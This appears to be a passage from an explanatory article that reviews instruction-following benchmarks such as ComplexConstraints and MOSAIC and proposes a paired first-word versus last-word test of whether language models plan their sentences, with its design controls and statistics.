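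In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, meeting every criterion on 40.4% of prompts. A model can meet most criteria and still score this low. The typical prompt has 19 criteria, and a model that met each one 95% of the time, independently, would pass only 38% of such prompts. The ranking is also uncertain, because the top seven models are within 7 points of each other and, with 75 prompts, the margin of error on a score of 40% can be as much as 11 points. GPT-5.4 scored 4.9%, while its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 38.7%. A difference in settings could explain such a large gap, but Mehta and colleagues don't list reasoning settings for these scores.

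ComplexConstraints includes what Surge AI calls planning constraints, but these require finding an arrangement, such as a filming schedule that suits five actors, rather than choosing words.

Mehta and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 similar prompts. Its score rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. LIFT-Train added less than one point to a different model's AdvancedIF score. The gains suggest that ComplexConstraints measures something useful beyond its own prompts, but they come from a single training run. Surge AI says that it helped Meta build AdvancedIF, which the paper describes as independently designed, so the gain on MultiChallenge is the better evidence.

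MOSAIC's constraints are more realistic than its prompts. Its prompts combine four kinds of business writing, such as marketing emails and internal memos, with eight products or services. The constraints are ones a company might set, such as keeping sentences under 25 words or avoiding superlatives without evidence. They apply to any task, so researchers can score compliance separately from the quality of the work.

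The researchers also balanced how often each constraint appears in lists of different lengths and, as far as possible, at different places in the list. They found that some models favor constraints near the beginning or end. Vasileva shuffled the constraints and found almost no effect of position, with an average correlation of 0.03 across 15 models. Both findings can be true, because opposite tendencies in different models would cancel out in the average.

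MOSAIC's "prompt-level" accuracy is easy to misread because IFEval uses the same term for the share of responses that meet every constraint. In MOSAIC, it is a per-constraint rate, the average share of constraints met in each response.

### A better test of planning

Professional tasks show whether a model can do a job, but usually not why it failed. To test whether a model can plan its words, researchers need requests that differ only in how much planning they require. COLLIE's prompts for first and last words came close, but they used different words. A better test could use pairs like this one:

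> Write one sentence of exactly ten words. The first word must be "music".

> Write one sentence of exactly ten words. The last word must be "music".

Both have solutions:

> Music from the kitchen kept the whole family awake tonight.

> The whole family stayed awake tonight because of loud music.

Both versions require the same word and the same length, so a rare word or bad counting should affect them about equally. If a model does worse on the second, it is probably because it has to prepare for the ending.

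Researchers need to choose the words carefully. "The" opens many sentences and ends almost none, while "today" can end nearly any sentence without preparation. Researchers could search a large collection of ten-word sentences for nouns that come first about as often as they come last. Suppose "music" opens 40 sentences in a million and ends another 40. Someone drawing sentences at random would need about 25,000 draws to find one that opens with "music", and about as many to find one that ends with it. Neither version of the task would then be harder just because it had fewer natural solutions.

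The same collection supplies a solution to each prompt, and researchers should run that solution through the checker before using the prompt. They should take new items from recent text for each round of testing and keep the solutions private, because otherwise a model may have seen the answers in training.

A second set of pairs would drop the length requirement. If last words were still harder, counting could not be the reason. If the difference disappeared, the difficulty would be in reaching a given word at an exact count.

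Developers may already train on fixed last words, since IFTrain includes them. The test should therefore keep some related types of constraint secret, such as a fixed second word paired with a fixed second-to-last word. A model that has learned to plan should do well on these too.

Each model should answer every prompt with reasoning on and off, using the same weights. Researchers should set a high limit on reasoning tokens, such as 16,000, and record how many the model uses. They should count cut-off and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. The prompt should say what counts as a word and ask for a single unformatted line. People should check a sample of passes as well as failures.

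Reasoning models may pass nearly every pair, as they do on COLLIE. If so, the test could require five sentences with either five fixed first words or five fixed last words. Small differences in reliability would then add up equally in both versions.

A sentence can meet the constraints and still be nonsense, such as "The weather by the old harbor was cold and music." Readers who don't know the constraints should therefore rate whether each sentence makes sense. The results should include the pass rate for each constraint, the pass rate for all constraints together, and the share of answers that meet every constraint and read naturally.

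People should take the test too, once with free editing and once with the delete key disabled. The second condition is closer to how a model writes without reasoning. If people also did worse on last words when they couldn't delete, the gap would reflect the difficulty of writing in order rather than a weakness specific to language models.

To compare the two versions, researchers can count the pairs on which a model passes only one. If it passes only the first-word version of b pairs and only the last-word version of c pairs, out of n, then

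gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose a model passes both versions in 240 pairs, only the first-word version in 100, only the last-word version in 20, and neither in 40. It scores 85% on first words and 65% on last words, a gap of 20 points with a margin of error of about 5 points.

| Design choice | Rival explanation it removes or reduces |
|---|---|
| Same required word in both versions | The word is rare or hard to spell |
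| Nouns equally common in both places | One version has more natural solutions |
| Same length, plus pairs with no set length | The model counts badly |
| A checked solution for every prompt | The request is impossible |
| New items from recent text | The model remembers the answer |
| Secret constraint types | The model has practiced this type |
| Same weights with reasoning on and off | The models differ in training or size |
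| High token limit, with lost answers counted separately | The answer was cut off or misread |
| Ratings by readers who don't know the constraint | The model forced the word in |

A model could still fail because it overlooked the instruction, since models seem more likely to overlook requirements that apply at the end of an answer. A sentence without "music" anywhere suggests that this happened, while one with "music" in eighth place suggests that the model tried to follow the instruction and failed. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt would test this more directly.

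A model could also pass with a stock sentence, such as "The one thing that my sister always wanted was music," which works with almost any noun. Researchers could remove the last word and see how well readers guess it from the rest. The word should be easier to guess from a sentence written with "music" in mind than from a stock sentence.

A model that reasons before answering could score high either by planning the sentence or by trying drafts until one fit. Where the reasoning is visible, researchers could count the drafts and see whether the model started from the ending. When the model answers without reasoning, they would need to examine its activations to find out when it began to prepare for the last word. The test also covers only single sentences and short paragraphs in English, so it would not show whether a model can prepare the ending of a story.
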